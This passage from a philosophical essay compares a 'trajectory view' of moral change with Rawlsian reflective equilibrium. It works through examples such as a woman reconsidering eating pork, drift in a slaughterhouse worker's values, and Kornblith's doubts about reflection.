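The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg (2003) is more cautious. In *Dynamic Ethics*, he thinks that we usually can't tell whether a moral change is progress, decline or adaptation while it is under way, because we have no fixed point to measure from. He gives the example of people in the Dutch churches who asked for slightly more sympathy for homosexuals in the 1960s, with no idea that they were taking a step towards same-sex marriage. Many other changes are adaptations, which are neither progress nor decline. When information technology changed, people needed new ideas about privacy, and these may suit the new conditions without being better than the old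 ones.

This seems too pessimistic about some cases. Someone who stops believing that women are too delicate to vote has corrected a mistake, and can know it at the time. But van der Burg usefully distinguishes between morality as a product, meaning a set of rules and judgments, and morality as a practice of acting, discussing and revising. Both views are necessary, but philosophers who look only at the product tend to search for its stable parts and neglect the changing ones, where people most need help.

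Pragmatists have rebuilt reflective equilibrium with this practice in mind. They drop the parts of Rawls's theory that come from Kant, or keep them only as aids to the imagination. They give moral inquiry three connected purposes: right action, reliable understanding and self-improvement. An understanding is reliable if a person is justified in acting on it. Ruth could test the principle about suffering by living without pork for a few months, and what she learned might lead her to change the principle as well as what she buys. She could stop inquiring, for now, when her view was as good as any alternative she knew of and she couldn't see how more inquiry would improve it.

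### Steps that lead nowhere

A community could end up somewhere bad, or return to where it started, even if every step improves on the one before. For example, a village choosing how to keep its pigs might have three things to consider.

| | Comfort of the pigs | Comfort of the workers | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded sheds | worst | middle | best |
| Roomy sheds | middle | best | worst |
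| Open fields | best | worst | middle |

The village keeps its pigs in crowded sheds, and it counts a change as an improvement if it does better on two of three considerations: the pigs' welfare, the workers' welfare and cost. Roomy sheds are better for the pigs and the workers, so the village builds them. Open fields are even better for the pigs and cheaper than roomy sheds, so it moves the pigs outdoors. But crowded sheds are cheaper still and better for the workers in winter, so the village goes back to them, even though it counted every change as an improvement.

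The villagers could avoid this by remembering where they had been, or by deciding how much each consideration matters and keeping to it. So people have to judge the direction of the whole path as well as each step, which requires values that stay fairly steady from one step to the next.

Small improvements can also distract people from large wrongs. A farm could give its sows a little more room every year while nobody asked whether the farm should exist. Buchanan and Powell admit that a step-by-step approach risks superficial reform. They think the approach is usually worth that risk if disadvantaged people can speak and others take them seriously, and if society tolerates bold experiments in living that show what very different arrangements would be like. Pigs can't speak for themselves, so in their case more depends on the experiments. Farms that keep no animals and families that have eaten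 well for years without meat let other people compare those ways of living with their own.

### Showing that a move removes an error

The philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to judge a single step without a complete scale of values. He thinks people despair of moral argument because they imagine it has to start from premises that any opponent must accept. In practice, people usually argue from what their particular opponent already believes. Taylor observes in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on killing people. They made excuses for ignoring it, claiming, for example, that their victims weren't really human or were a mortal danger, and reason can show that such excuses are false.

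Following Alasdair MacIntyre, Taylor looks for an asymmetry between two views. People may be able to explain the move from view A to view B as a gain in understanding, but have no equally plausible way to explain the move from B back to A as a gain. He describes three ways to show this asymmetry.

In the first, B explains why A kept running into trouble. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Some looked for something in the air that might be pushing it. Physicists after Galileo held that steady motion needs no mover, so they could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the earlier search had failed.

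In the second, B succeeds in a way that people who hold A have to recognize but can't explain. Modern science, for example, gave people enormous control over nature. Aristotelians did not think such control was the mark of real knowledge, but on their assumptions, people who merely tinkered with nature should never have got very far.

Taylor finds a moral parallel in the decline of public torture. People in the eighteenth century already thought pain was bad, but they also thought that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. Once people stopped believing in this order, they no longer had a reason to override the badness of pain, so they didn't need a new first principle to change their view.

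The third way is more direct. A person can sometimes recognize that the step itself removed a mistake, such as a confusion or the neglect of something relevant. Taylor describes a boy called Pete who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. Pete feels cheated because he vaguely assumes the eldest child deserves more. When he puts this assumption into words, he sees that he doesn't believe it, and his resentment fades. Because he knows how he reached his new view, he can be confident that it is better.

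All three arguments support a comparative claim, that B is better than A "whatever is ultimately true", and someone may later show that C is better than B. They therefore suit the trajectory view well. Taylor accepts that they may fail between people from very different cultures, who may share too little to argue from.

### Testing Ruth's change of mind

Ruth's new view explains why she could never say what made dogs different from pigs. She had ignored the pigs' suffering because she liked bacon and everyone around her ate it. A study by Piazza and Loughnan gives this explanation some independent support. The pork eaters in it took intelligence into account for tapirs but not for pigs.

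The butcher can argue the reverse, that Ruth's feelings for dogs may have spilled over onto animals that have no claim on her, and that she would correct this mistake by returning to pork. This is reasonable, but it fits the evidence less well, because Piazza and Loughnan's participants also showed concern for the invented trablans, which nobody has kept as pets. Concern for animals therefore doesn't seem to be just an overflow of affection for companions. The two moves are not equally well supported, though the butcher could still deny that the wider concern is correct.

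The farm visit fits Taylor's third kind of argument. Ruth already believed that suffering mattered and that the sows suffered, but she had paid no attention to their suffering. She could return to her old view only by ceasing to pay attention again, which would not correct any mistake.

This also helps with the worry that Ruth was only disgusted, as she might be by surgery. Someone who feels sick at an operation can return to their old view by considering more of the relevant facts, such as that the patient is unconscious and will be better off. Ruth can look for facts about the sows that would restore her old view in the same way. If she finds none, she has some reason to think her reaction was more than disgust.

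Daniel's film does badly because it misled Ruth about ordinary farms, though it also drew her attention to pigs, which may have removed one error. When she learns the truth, she will correct a mistake by trusting her new view less. She may still conclude that ordinary farms are bad enough to condemn, but that will be a new step, taken for a different reason.

*Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) argues that Taylor's position still leads to relativism, and that even a successful argument of this kind would not show that someone who kept rejecting the practice it defended was irrational. The butcher might admit that Ruth's story is better than his and keep his view anyway. This is a fair limit on what Taylor can show about the butcher. But Ruth wanted to know whether her own change was an improvement, and she can answer that without showing that anyone else is irrational.

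### Finding the words

Pete improved when he put a vague feeling into words, but sometimes the words don't exist yet. In *Moral Articulation*, Matthew Congdon studies how people find words for wrongs that had no name. One of his examples is sexual harassment. Before campaigners began to use the phrase in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have known that something was wrong but had only words like "flirting" to describe it. With the new phrase, women could recognize that they had suffered the same thing, complain about it and ask for laws against it.

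Congdon thinks new moral words reveal something real and also help create new moral possibilities. He discusses Maurice and Clive, lovers in an E. M. Forster novel who live in a society with no decent words for their love. In a Syndicate symposium on Congdon's book, Kristina Gehrman adds that as they find words for it, they can also do new things, such as write a love letter or be faithful to each other. Congdon agrees, and thinks Maurice might learn what a love letter is partly by writing one. He can call this progress without a final moral vocabulary, because the new words direct people's attention better than the old ones did.

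Gehrman doubts that people can know when this has happened. She considers critics who think marriage oppresses everyone. If they are right, the campaign for same-sex marriage extended an institution it should have helped to end, and people could find this out only after they had married and built lives around it. Congdon concedes the point. When people adopt a misleading moral concept, their mistake is more than intellectual, because they then reshape the world to fit the concept.

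Ruth faces this uncertainty when she meets the word "speciesism", which the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 for prejudice in favour of one's own species. The word names a bias that people had trouble seeing if she is right about pigs, but it makes a sensible distinction look like racism if the butcher is right. She can't tell who is right from how natural the word feels after a year of using it.

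### Values a person only partly grasps

So far Ruth has corrected views using values she already had. People also try to acquire new values, which they can't fully understand beforehand. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She needs the class because she doesn't love the music yet, but she is trying to learn to value it rather than just get a good grade.

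Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that she acts on it in anticipation of a better reason she can't yet give. The student may motivate herself with thoughts of the grade or of seeming cultured, but she knows that these aren't the real point, which she expects to understand later. Ruth might volunteer at a pig sanctuary for the same kind of reason. She suspects that people who care for pigs appreciate something she doesn't, and she wants to find out what it is by learning to care for pigs herself.

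Callard's account explains how someone can change their values rationally without having good enough reasons in advance. Like the idealized self, the person Ruth hopes to become has some authority over her present self. But Ruth has to become this person through her own work, and she can compare her experience with that of volunteers who have already done it. She can't rule out disappointment, because she may find after a year that there was nothing more to appreciate, or that she has merely become sentimental.

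Which values a person can acquire depends on where they start. In *Putting Ideals in Their Place*, Russell (2016) therefore asks first how people actually manage to change, and then which of those changes would be improvements. Many philosophers instead start by describing a perfectly virtuous person and then ask how to become one.

His answer to the first question comes from Aristotle, who thought people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, by practising with guidance and feedback. The feedback is much poorer for virtues. A learner driver who presses the brake finds out at once whether it works, while someone who gives money to a friend in need may never learn whether it helped. But writers and painters also learn with poor feedback, partly by taking criticism and by distrusting their first reactions.

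Russell still thinks ideals are useful, because people need to know what counts as better. To be generous, a person must also be fair and sensible, since giving away what belongs to someone else isn't generous. Imagining someone with all the virtues reminds us of such connections. But the ideal doesn't determine what to do next. Russell compares choosing the next step to coaching a team. A good coach picks the best play the players can run instead of designing a perfect one that they can't.

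For Ruth, this might mean giving up factory-farmed pork now and leaving the question of insects for later. Russell's approach gives her an ideal of compassion to guide her steps, so they are less likely to lead nowhere. She doesn't need to know whether she could ever live up to that ideal. The danger is that she will underestimate what she can do, since people who like bacon may easily conclude that giving it up is not feasible.

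### Growth and corruption

The hardest objection to the trajectory view concerns people who change for the worse and think they have grown. Suppose Ruth takes a job in a slaughterhouse instead of volunteering at the sanctuary. In the first week she can't sleep. After a year the work no longer troubles her, and she says she has got over her squeamishness and learned where food comes from. Like Pete, she had a confused feeling, she faced it, and it went away.

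Michael DePaul, who defended the radical version of reflective equilibrium, took this danger seriously. In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), he argued that good moral inquiry requires a well-developed capacity for moral judgment as well as coherent beliefs. Friendship, grief, novels and films can develop this capacity, but experience can also damage it. A person may remain naive by avoiding disturbing experiences or be corrupted by seeking them out, and it is often impossible to know beforehand which will happen.

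The person's approval afterwards is weak evidence, since the experience may have changed the capacity they use to judge it. This problem affects Taylor's third argument most, which relies on someone's confidence that they have cleared up a confusion. Pete's case convinces us partly because Taylor tells us that Pete really was confused. A less sympathetic narrator could say that Pete's parents and a social worker talked him out of a fair complaint.

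A surgeon also stops being upset by blood, usually for the better, because the surgeon can then pay closer attention to the patient. If Ruth is calmer but can still tell a frightened pig from a quiet one, and acts on the difference, her change may resemble the surgeon's. If she no longer notices the difference, she has lost an ability, even if she calls the change growing up. Her story about squeamishness would then leave out that loss, and a colleague who remembered how she used to handle the animals could point it out.

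She might also notice the pigs' fear as clearly as ever and no longer care. She has lost no information and made no factual mistake. She would call her old concern a confusion, while the earlier Ruth would call her new indifference a loss, and each could explain how the other came to her view. To say which of them is right, we have to rely on our own judgment that an animal's fear matters.

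## How the trajectory view differs from Rawls's method

After Ruth has worked in the slaughterhouse for a year, her views might be consistent. She no longer cares about the pigs' fear, so nothing she believes conflicts with her work. Someone who looks at how she came to hold her views will want to know why she stopped caring, but a check of only whether her judgments and principles agree may find nothing wrong.

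This is the main difference between wide reflective equilibrium and the trajectory view, and five others go with it.

| | Wide reflective equilibrium | Trajectory view |
|---|---|---|
| What people assess | Whether a person's views agree after a wide search | Whether each change was an improvement, and where the changes lead |
| Stopping point | Agreement, which a new case may upset | None needed |
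| Starting views | Some weight, from very little to a good deal | Something to improve on |
| Order and history | Can affect which equilibrium a person reaches | Part of what makes a change good or bad |
| Experience and other people | Sources of things to consider | Often the steps themselves |
| Standards | Usually the same throughout | May improve along the way |

Norman Daniels, in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a reflective equilibrium as the "end-point" of deliberation. In one of his examples, people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, while people don't change race. A rule that treated people differently by age throughout their lives would not create inequalities between persons as a racial rule would. Some of them now think that rationing by age might be acceptable. For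 a Rawlsian, this change matters because it brings their views closer to agreement. On the trajectory view, the change is progress if it corrected a mistake, even if their views never agree.

Starting views matter to a Rawlsian partly because they keep people on the subject. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that a theory that gave promises no force could hardly count as a theory of promises. On the trajectory view, people compare each outlook with the one before it, so their first views may matter less over time.

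People may also change their minds about what makes an outlook better. In the formal model described earlier, a person decides how much simplicity matters and keeps to that decision. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether people may revise such aims. A trajectory theorist can count such a revision as an improvement. For instance, Ruth might first want the simplest principle and later decide that being able to live by it matters more.

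### The contrast in symbols

Let x stand for an outlook, meaning all the moral judgments and principles a person holds at one time. Let R be the rule by which she revises it, so that R(x) is her outlook after one round of revision. An outlook is an equilibrium if the rule leaves it unchanged:

R(x) = x

This condition involves only one outlook and one rule, so what a person believed last year doesn't matter unless the rule refers to the past.

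A trajectory is a sequence of outlooks x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. In the simplest version of the trajectory view, it is a good one if each outlook improves on the last. With ≻ for "improves on", this means:

xₜ₊₁ ≻ xₜ for every step t

The value of an equilibrium depends on the rule for revising one's views. If Ruth's rule is never to change her mind, any outlook she could have is an equilibrium. Rawls's rule for a wide search is far more demanding.

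Even with a good rule, a person may stop too early, at an outlook that is not ideal. Beisbart and colleagues started their computer model from 500 random sets of commitments, and in 95% of cases it stopped at an outlook with the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those cases, the theory accounted for all the commitments and nothing else. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later study of four versions of the model, found that such complete agreement was rather uncommon in all of them.

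The trajectory condition doesn't require a best outlook. Suppose there is no end to the questions about how to treat animals, and each year Ruth answers one more of them well without making her earlier answers worse. Her outlook improves every year, so no year's outlook is the best. She never reaches an equilibrium, because there is always another question.

There may also be no best outlook because some outlooks can't be ranked against each other. Giving up pork might be better than buying the cheapest pork, and so might buying it only from farms where pigs live well. Ruth can know that both are improvements without knowing which of the two is better.

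But "improves on" has to mean more than "seems better to her at the time". Suppose she arrives at the slaughterhouse giving a pig's distress the same weight as a dog's, say 100. Each month a colleague persuades her that she is still a little sentimental, and she approves of lowering the weight by 10. After ten months it is 0. She approved every step, but at the start she would have rejected the result with horror.

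A person can approve every step toward a view she would have rejected at the start, because she judges each step by the standards she has at the time. Such a change can be for the better. Some of the Dutch churchgoers in van der Burg's example would probably have rejected same-sex marriage in the 1960s. So neither a person's initial rejection of a view nor her approval along the way shows whether the path to it was good.

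The formal version of reflective equilibrium has some protection against drift because it always measures faithfulness from a person's first commitments. In the tenth month, Ruth would have to compare 0 with 100 rather than with 10. A trajectory theorist can get the same protection by comparing each outlook with much earlier ones. But this protection would have slowed the Dutch churches as well as Ruth, and it disappears if first commitments get no weight.

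### A settled bigot

Victor thinks his town should spend less on an ethnic minority than on everyone else. This fits his principle that people owe most to their own kind, and he hasn't changed his mind in thirty years.

His views are in narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium would be harder for him to reach, because he also believes that the minority are lazy, and the town's employment records show that they aren't. Beisbart and Brun insist that background beliefs like this one need support of their own. They note that many people who once fell for the gambler's fallacy, thinking for example that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, have corrected themselves. They expect wide reflection to push people to correct other bad starting points in a similar way.

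But Victor may give up his belief about laziness and keep his principle. If he has considered the alternatives and still thinks his own kind matter more, he may be in wide equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun, like Kauppinen and Hirvelä, think coherence can't create credibility from nothing, so they can deny that he is justified. Victor will reply that his commitments were already credible.

The trajectory view has more trouble with Victor than we might expect, because he has taken no steps to criticize. A trajectory theorist has to say that Victor is refusing a step that would improve his outlook, and this relies on the judgment that the minority matter as much as he does. I agree with that judgment, but Victor doesn't. Wide equilibrium does slightly better, because it requires him to examine rival views even if he has no wish to change his own.

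### Someone who never settles

At 25, Helen thinks that any adult who wants help to die should get it, and all her judgments fit this principle. Then she becomes a hospice nurse. She meets patients who ask to die because they feel they are a burden, and others whose last weeks are worse than anything she had imagined. She revises her principle, a year later another patient makes her revise it again, and at 60 she is still revising it.

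Helen has never stayed in equilibrium since she started nursing. Beisbart and Brun would not fault her for this, because they treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach without reaching. But it is less clear that she has approached it, since her views conflicted more at 35 than at 25.

A Rawlsian can answer that Helen's tidy view at 25 was never close to a wide equilibrium, because she hadn't encountered most of what bears on the question. This seems right, but nobody knows what she would think after considering all of it, so nobody can measure her distance from wide equilibrium. To find out whether she has made progress, she has to look at the changes in her view and ask, for instance, whether the patients who felt like a burden showed her something she had missed.

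Beisbart and Brun raise this problem themselves. They ask whether a step counts as progress only when it brings a person closer to equilibrium, or whether some steps are progress in their own right. They think philosophers have hardly explored the question. Helen's case suggests that at least some steps are progress in their own right.

Her restlessness is a virtue only if her later views keep what she learned earlier. If she favours choice after every painful death and caution after every patient who felt pressured, she is only reacting to the latest case.

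### The same books in opposite order

Priya and Tom start with the same views about animals and read the same two books in different orders. One book argues that suffering is equally bad whoever suffers. The other argues that people owe most to those they live with, including their animals. Priya reads the book about suffering first, and the book about loyalty then seems to her like a list of excuses. Tom reads the book about loyalty first and then finds the book about suffering cold. Both have considered both sides, but each settles into an equilibrium that the other rejects.

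Beisbart and Brun describe two ways this could happen. First, people have limited minds and can't try every order of dealing with their conflicting beliefs. Second, two positions may really be equally good. They compare this with physics, where rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics each do better by some standards and worse by others. They conclude that no theory of justification can promise a unique answer, so Priya and Tom may both be justified.

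The trajectory view doesn't settle which reader is right either, but it gives both a reason to examine the point where their views diverged. Tom has to ask whether the book about suffering would have seemed cold to him if he had read it first. If not, the reading order explains part of what he credits to the arguments. Priya has to ask the same about her excuses.

A Rawlsian can give them this advice too, since a wide search should include what psychologists know about order effects. The two views diverge if Tom never finds out that the order swayed him. His outlook may still be in equilibrium, but one of the steps that led to it was poor.

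### The Rawlsian reply

Followers of Rawls may find this comparison unfair. Rawls allowed for radical changes of view and doubted that anyone could reach the ideal. Daniels adds in his encyclopedia entry that an equilibrium need not be stable, because people may modify it as new elements enter their thinking. If the end-point keeps moving in this way, Rawls's method is not very different from one with no end-point.

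Other defenders loosen the method further. François Schroeter, whose work is discussed in the more recent Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, values the Socratic work of turning vague hunches into explicit beliefs even when it doesn't lead to a "stable resting point". DePaul and Knight allow for new experiences, and Knight also allows for other people's views. Elgin holds that a person's standards need justifying too, so they are also open to revision.

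Rawls's method may be less solitary than his critics think. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, reads it as social, citing a passage in *Political Liberalism* where Rawls calls it "a dialogue; indeed, an omnilogue".

Van der Burg comes closest to the trajectory view. He keeps reflective equilibrium but cares more about the process than the product. People have to decide now how to treat patients and animals, so they need what he calls "temporary closures", after which they should remain ready to start again. He also gives up the idea that people get closer to an underlying moral truth as their views change.

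The trajectory view in turn depends on coherence. When Ruth judges that visiting the pig farm corrected an oversight, she relies on her belief that suffering matters. She is checking one change against the rest of what she thinks, as Rawls recommended.

The reply removes most of the contrast between the trajectory view and Rawls's method over starting views, experience and other people. Rawlsians disagree among themselves about these at least as much as they disagree with trajectory theorists. Both groups would give Ruth much the same advice, which is to visit the farm, listen to the butcher and be willing to change her mind.

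But a difference of emphasis can matter in practice. Van der Burg gives the example of the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed. People can in theory revise these principles through reflective equilibrium, but they have quoted them so often that the principles have become known as the "Georgetown mantra". Van der Burg thinks such principles become harder to change the longer they seem to work.

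He also worries that a strict demand for coherence holds back new ideas, because a new idea usually conflicts with old ones at first. For example, many people sense that animals have value in themselves, though he thinks nobody has yet explained this satisfactorily. If they had to make all their views cohere now, they might drop the idea before anyone could develop it.

### Changing an entrenched view

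The Rawlsian reply assumes that people can make large changes by working on their own outlook. The philosophers Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji doubt this. According to Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), they think a well-developed position is very hard to dislodge using only considerations its holder accepts. Checking it for consistency only tidies it up. A trusted critic can do more, because the holder may begin to hear the criticisms as his own. He becomes unsure which premises are his, and a new view can emerge from the confusion.

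Millgram thinks they overestimate how solid most positions are. In his experience, most positions, including his own, tend to fail when someone challenges them on their own terms. He thinks people keep them because they refuse to look at the flaws. For example, when Socrates shows Euthyphro that he can't say what piety is, Euthyphro doesn't change his mind but leaves, saying he is late for something. Millgram also cites Nietzsche's idea that a value can overcome itself, as when training in intellectual honesty leads someone to question its value.

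If he is right, Victor's thirty years of certainty may come more from his habit of changing the subject than from the strength of his outlook. But Victor's most basic commitment is a preference for his own kind, and that preference may not contain any flaw for a critic to challenge.

Millgram's other, more serious objection is that Fisch and Benbaji describe an effective process but don't show that it is legitimate. If Victor's position commits him to rejecting a premise, and he accepts it because he trusts his friend, why isn't he just making a mistake? Millgram compares this to couples who come to share opinions and tastes. Their old opinions often return after they break up, which suggests they had only lost track of what they thought. He expects changes of view to last when people understand them to be legitimate.

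However, how long a moral change lasts is a poor test of its legitimacy. Ruth's indifference to pigs could last for the rest of her life if she keeps her job, while a good change may fade because nobody around her supports it. The trajectory view still lacks an account of what makes a step legitimate.

Millgram doubts that equilibrium can fill this gap, because he thinks it justifies views only in certain areas. It works for grammar, since a language has to be usable by its speakers. It suits Rawls's political project because citizens have to find their institutions reasonable. It would have been useless to the physicists who developed quantum electrodynamics, since nature doesn't have to match anyone's intuitions. He thinks it has been unsuccessful in moral theory. This judgment may be too harsh, because people also need moral principles they can understand and apply, though a principle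 can be easy to live by and still be wrong.

Outside the areas where equilibrium works, he suggests using it as a signal to start again. He imagines an inventor who builds robot scientists. Each has a small stock of beliefs and investigates whenever it finds a contradiction among them. A robot that runs out of contradictions is in equilibrium and stops discovering anything. The inventor then gives it some beliefs from robots that already agree with it on most things, which it holds with varying degrees of commitment. These create new contradictions, so the robot starts investigating again.

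For Ruth, this would mean trying out some of the butcher's views about animals once her own have settled. Millgram admits that only experiments could show whether the strategy works, and that the inventor needs some independent way to tell good results from bad ones. It would also be silly to unsettle some beliefs, such as what one's own name is. And Victor's trusted neighbours may be bigots too, so borrowing their beliefs could make him worse.

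### What the reply leaves standing

Suppose that after showing Ruth his misleading film, Daniel secretly chose everything she read about farming for the next five years. She compared all the views she came across and brought her own views into agreement with one another. Another woman reached the same outlook through free and varied reading. If only the state of their views matters, the two women have reflected equally well. On the trajectory view they have not, even if Ruth never discovers what Daniel did.

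Beisbart and colleagues note that people can value the rules of reflection only for the outlooks they lead to, or can value following them for its own sake. Their model takes the first approach, but they suggest that others could define equilibrium to include conditions on the process of reflection. A Rawlsian who did this could criticize what Daniel did to Ruth, but would then be judging her history as well as her final views.

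Rawlsians and trajectory theorists also disagree about what it shows when someone's moral views stop changing. A Rawlsian takes stability after a wide search as a sign of success, though not a guarantee, while a trajectory theorist doesn't count it by itself as evidence of improvement. One reason for caution is that people may reach an equilibrium individually much more easily than they reach agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get the members to converge on a small number of equilibria.

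Still, Rawls's method is better for detecting drift, because it requires all of a person's views to fit together, including those she formed long ago. In her third month at the slaughterhouse, Ruth might have seen that her new view of pigs conflicted with what she still believed about dogs. By the tenth month, she might have changed her mind about dogs too, which would have removed the conflict.

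## Criteria for telling improvement from mere change

If Daniel secretly chose everything Ruth read about farming for five years, most people would think he had spoiled her reflection, even if her views ended up sensible and consistent. To defend this verdict, we need to know what a good change of view requires.

Trial by combat, in which the winner of a fight counts as being in the right, is an obviously bad way to settle a moral question. A realist can object that winning a fight has no connection with the moral truth. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, can't rely on that objection, because he doesn't think moral inquiry discovers truths that are independent of people. Critics may then ask how moral inquiry differs from mob psychology, in which people catch opinions from the crowd. Lenman answers that people using a good method attend to the right things. If I have enslaved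 you, those include your welfare and freedom, and we consider neither when we settle the question by fighting.

Philosophers have made this answer more specific by proposing criteria for the conditions in which people reflect, the steps they take, their relation to the change in their views, and the result of that change.

### Conditions

A person reflects in good conditions if she has true information, is calm and has no stake in the answer. Rawls uses similar conditions to pick out considered judgments, and theories of the idealized self nearly always require true information. The argument for these conditions is that ignorance, panic and self-interest lead people to conclusions for reasons unrelated to the question.

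Lenman treats the conditions as tests of stability. A judgment someone makes in fear doesn't count unless she still stands by it after calming down. This is more sensible than a ban on strong feeling, because it lets Ruth be upset at the pig farm and check her judgment a week later.

Slavery is a serious counterexample to the requirement that people judging a moral question have no stake in it. Enslaved people had more to gain from abolition than anyone else, and they also knew best what slavery was like. A rule that discounted their judgments would have left the question to people who knew less about it. It also matters which conclusion a person's stake favors. Ruth likes bacon, so we have reason to be suspicious if she decides that eating pork is fine, but much less reason if she decides that it is wrong.

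Even perfect conditions for reflection may not be enough to produce a good moral judgment. An official in a distant capital could know everything about a famine, have nothing to gain from either choice, and calmly decide to let it continue.

### Steps

A step responds to reasons if the person changes her view because of something that bears on the question. Lenman's example is Ian, who at 13 enjoys bullying a smaller boy called Mark. At 15 he has stopped and feels ashamed. He used to notice mainly whether Mark's reactions were funny, but now he notices how much distress he caused and thinks the distress makes the fun irrelevant.

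One test is whether the same method of persuasion would have worked for any message. Carlsmith finds this test imperfect. People grow attached to their home town, and would have grown attached to a different one if they had been born there, but few would call this brainwashing. A novel that turned its readers into egoists through its particular content would pass the test, but an altruist could still reasonably hesitate to read it.

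Anyone applying the criterion must decide what bears on the question. Lenman admits that he seems to be moralizing when he calls Ian's change an improvement. He thinks this is unavoidable, because working out which ways of forming moral beliefs are good is mostly part of ethics.

People should also consider the best opposing arguments and talk with those their views affect, since others often notice what they have missed. Kitcher's ideal conversation includes both, while wide reflective equilibrium requires considering the arguments but not always meeting the people. However, Ambardekar (2024), in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, cites work suggesting that moderate disagreement helps discussion, while deep disagreement leads people to see one another as irrational or immoral and to hold their views more firmly. He adds that public debate about slavery achieved much less in the United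 States than in Britain.

The order in which a person meets ideas shouldn't decide what she concludes, because order is not evidence about the moral question. There are exceptions, because order can affect understanding. A student who reads the replies to an argument before the argument itself, for example, may never grasp it. Order therefore counts against a view only if it changed the person's conclusion without affecting how well she understood the alternatives.

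The trajectory view relies on these criteria more than its rivals do.

### The person who changes

A person owns a changed view if she holds it for reasons she understands and accepts, not because someone pressured or tricked her into it. Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, offers a reason to care about this. He asks why reflecting on our beliefs would be better than simply having accurate ones, and he finds the usual answers unsatisfying. If I doubt that my bank opens on Saturdays, I can phone the bank without examining how my mind works. Grimm concludes that people who reflect exercise a kind of autonomy over their beliefs, and that the value of this is moral or ethical.

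A person can own terrible values. Victor, the settled bigot, may own his views as fully as anyone does. A small child can also improve without owning her values, by learning not to hit her brother long before she understands why. So ownership doesn't show that someone's values have improved. It is more relevant to whether other people have treated that person properly.

Endorsement is a person's approval of a value or a change of value. Subjectivists rely on it most, because they think a person's values get their authority over her only from her own attitudes. She can approve before, during or after the change, but beforehand she may not understand what she is approving. During the change, she may approve of ten small steps whose sum would have horrified her, as Ruth did at the slaughterhouse. Afterwards, she judges the change by standards that it may have altered.

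### The result

Reflective equilibrium aims at coherence, which is valuable because two beliefs that contradict each other can't both be right. Lenman defends reflective equilibrium but denies that coherence matters above everything else. If it did, it could be sensible to turn ourselves into people we now loathe, as long as their values fitted together better than ours.

Realists care most about reliability. A method is reliable if it leads to true beliefs much more often than to false ones. Reliability is hard to check in ethics because we can't count how often people get moral questions right unless we already have the answers.

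Pragmatists ask whether a change solved the problem that prompted the reflection. This keeps reflection connected to people's lives, but Ruth could solve her problem with pork by learning not to think about pigs, which wouldn't improve her moral views.

A view stays open to correction if the person who holds it could still recognize that it was wrong and give it up. Trajectory theorists have a special reason to value this openness, since they don't expect any step to be the last. But someone who reconsiders whether torture is wrong whenever he hears a clever argument for it is no better than someone who refuses to. Openness matters more on questions where careful people still disagree.

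### Kornblith's challenge

Most of these criteria assume that reflecting tends to improve people's views. Kornblith (2019), in *Don’t Think Twice, It’s Alright*, traces this assumption to common sense. We tend to think that someone who reflects takes charge of her beliefs, while someone who never reflects is just hoping that hers are accurate. Kornblith argues that both common sense and philosophy have vastly overestimated what reflection achieves.

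*Epistemic Justification and Reflection* says that the point of reflecting is to make our beliefs more likely to be true, and that equilibrium is at most a means to this. If a community settles its disputes by asking a muddled soothsayer, its members may be able to answer every challenge they recognize and still be wrong about nearly everything. An individual's reflection can likewise form a "protective bubble" around bad beliefs.

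Chudnoff (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, sets out the rest of the argument in four steps:

1. Beliefs that survive reflection are better than others only if surviving it makes them more reliable.
2. It makes them more reliable only if reflection is itself reliable.
3. Reflection is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs.
4. Psychology shows that they can't.

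Ambardekar describes some of the evidence for the last step. In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson found that people chose stockings from the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those from the left-hand end. When asked why, people mentioned things like the knit and the workmanship. Ruth might similarly say that pork is fine because pigs aren't very bright, when the real cause of her view is that she likes bacon.

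Ambardekar finds a separate argument in Kornblith's work that reflection rarely changes people's minds for the better. People remember the evidence for their own views more easily and look harder for flaws in the evidence against them. According to a review of his essay collection *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, Kornblith compares some of the mental processes involved to "yes-men".

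One reply is that reflection has other kinds of value. Chudnoff objects that Kornblith simply assumes that only reliability makes one belief better than another. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, adds that reflection can give people coherence, understanding and explanations, even when their beliefs already come from reliable sources. Kornblith grants that reflection can bring these benefits, but says they belong to the person's wider set of beliefs and don't improve the particular belief she reflected on. Perrine thinks this restriction is ad hoc, since Kornblith gives no reason why only reliability should count when we assess a single belief.

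Perrine is right that these things are worth having. If Ruth understands why pigs matter, she can work out what to think about fish. But understanding doesn't make her more likely to be right about pigs, since people can build detailed, well-organized explanations on a false moral principle. The reply gives Ruth a reason to reflect, but it doesn't show that reflection will improve her values.

Ambardekar instead accepts, for the sake of argument, that only reliability counts. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler but can't tell what first made him suspicious. The detective doesn't need to know, because he can go through the evidence again. When he does, he discovers that a businessman planted some of it to frame the butler. In the same way, Ruth can look again at the facts about pigs without first finding out how far bacon has influenced her.

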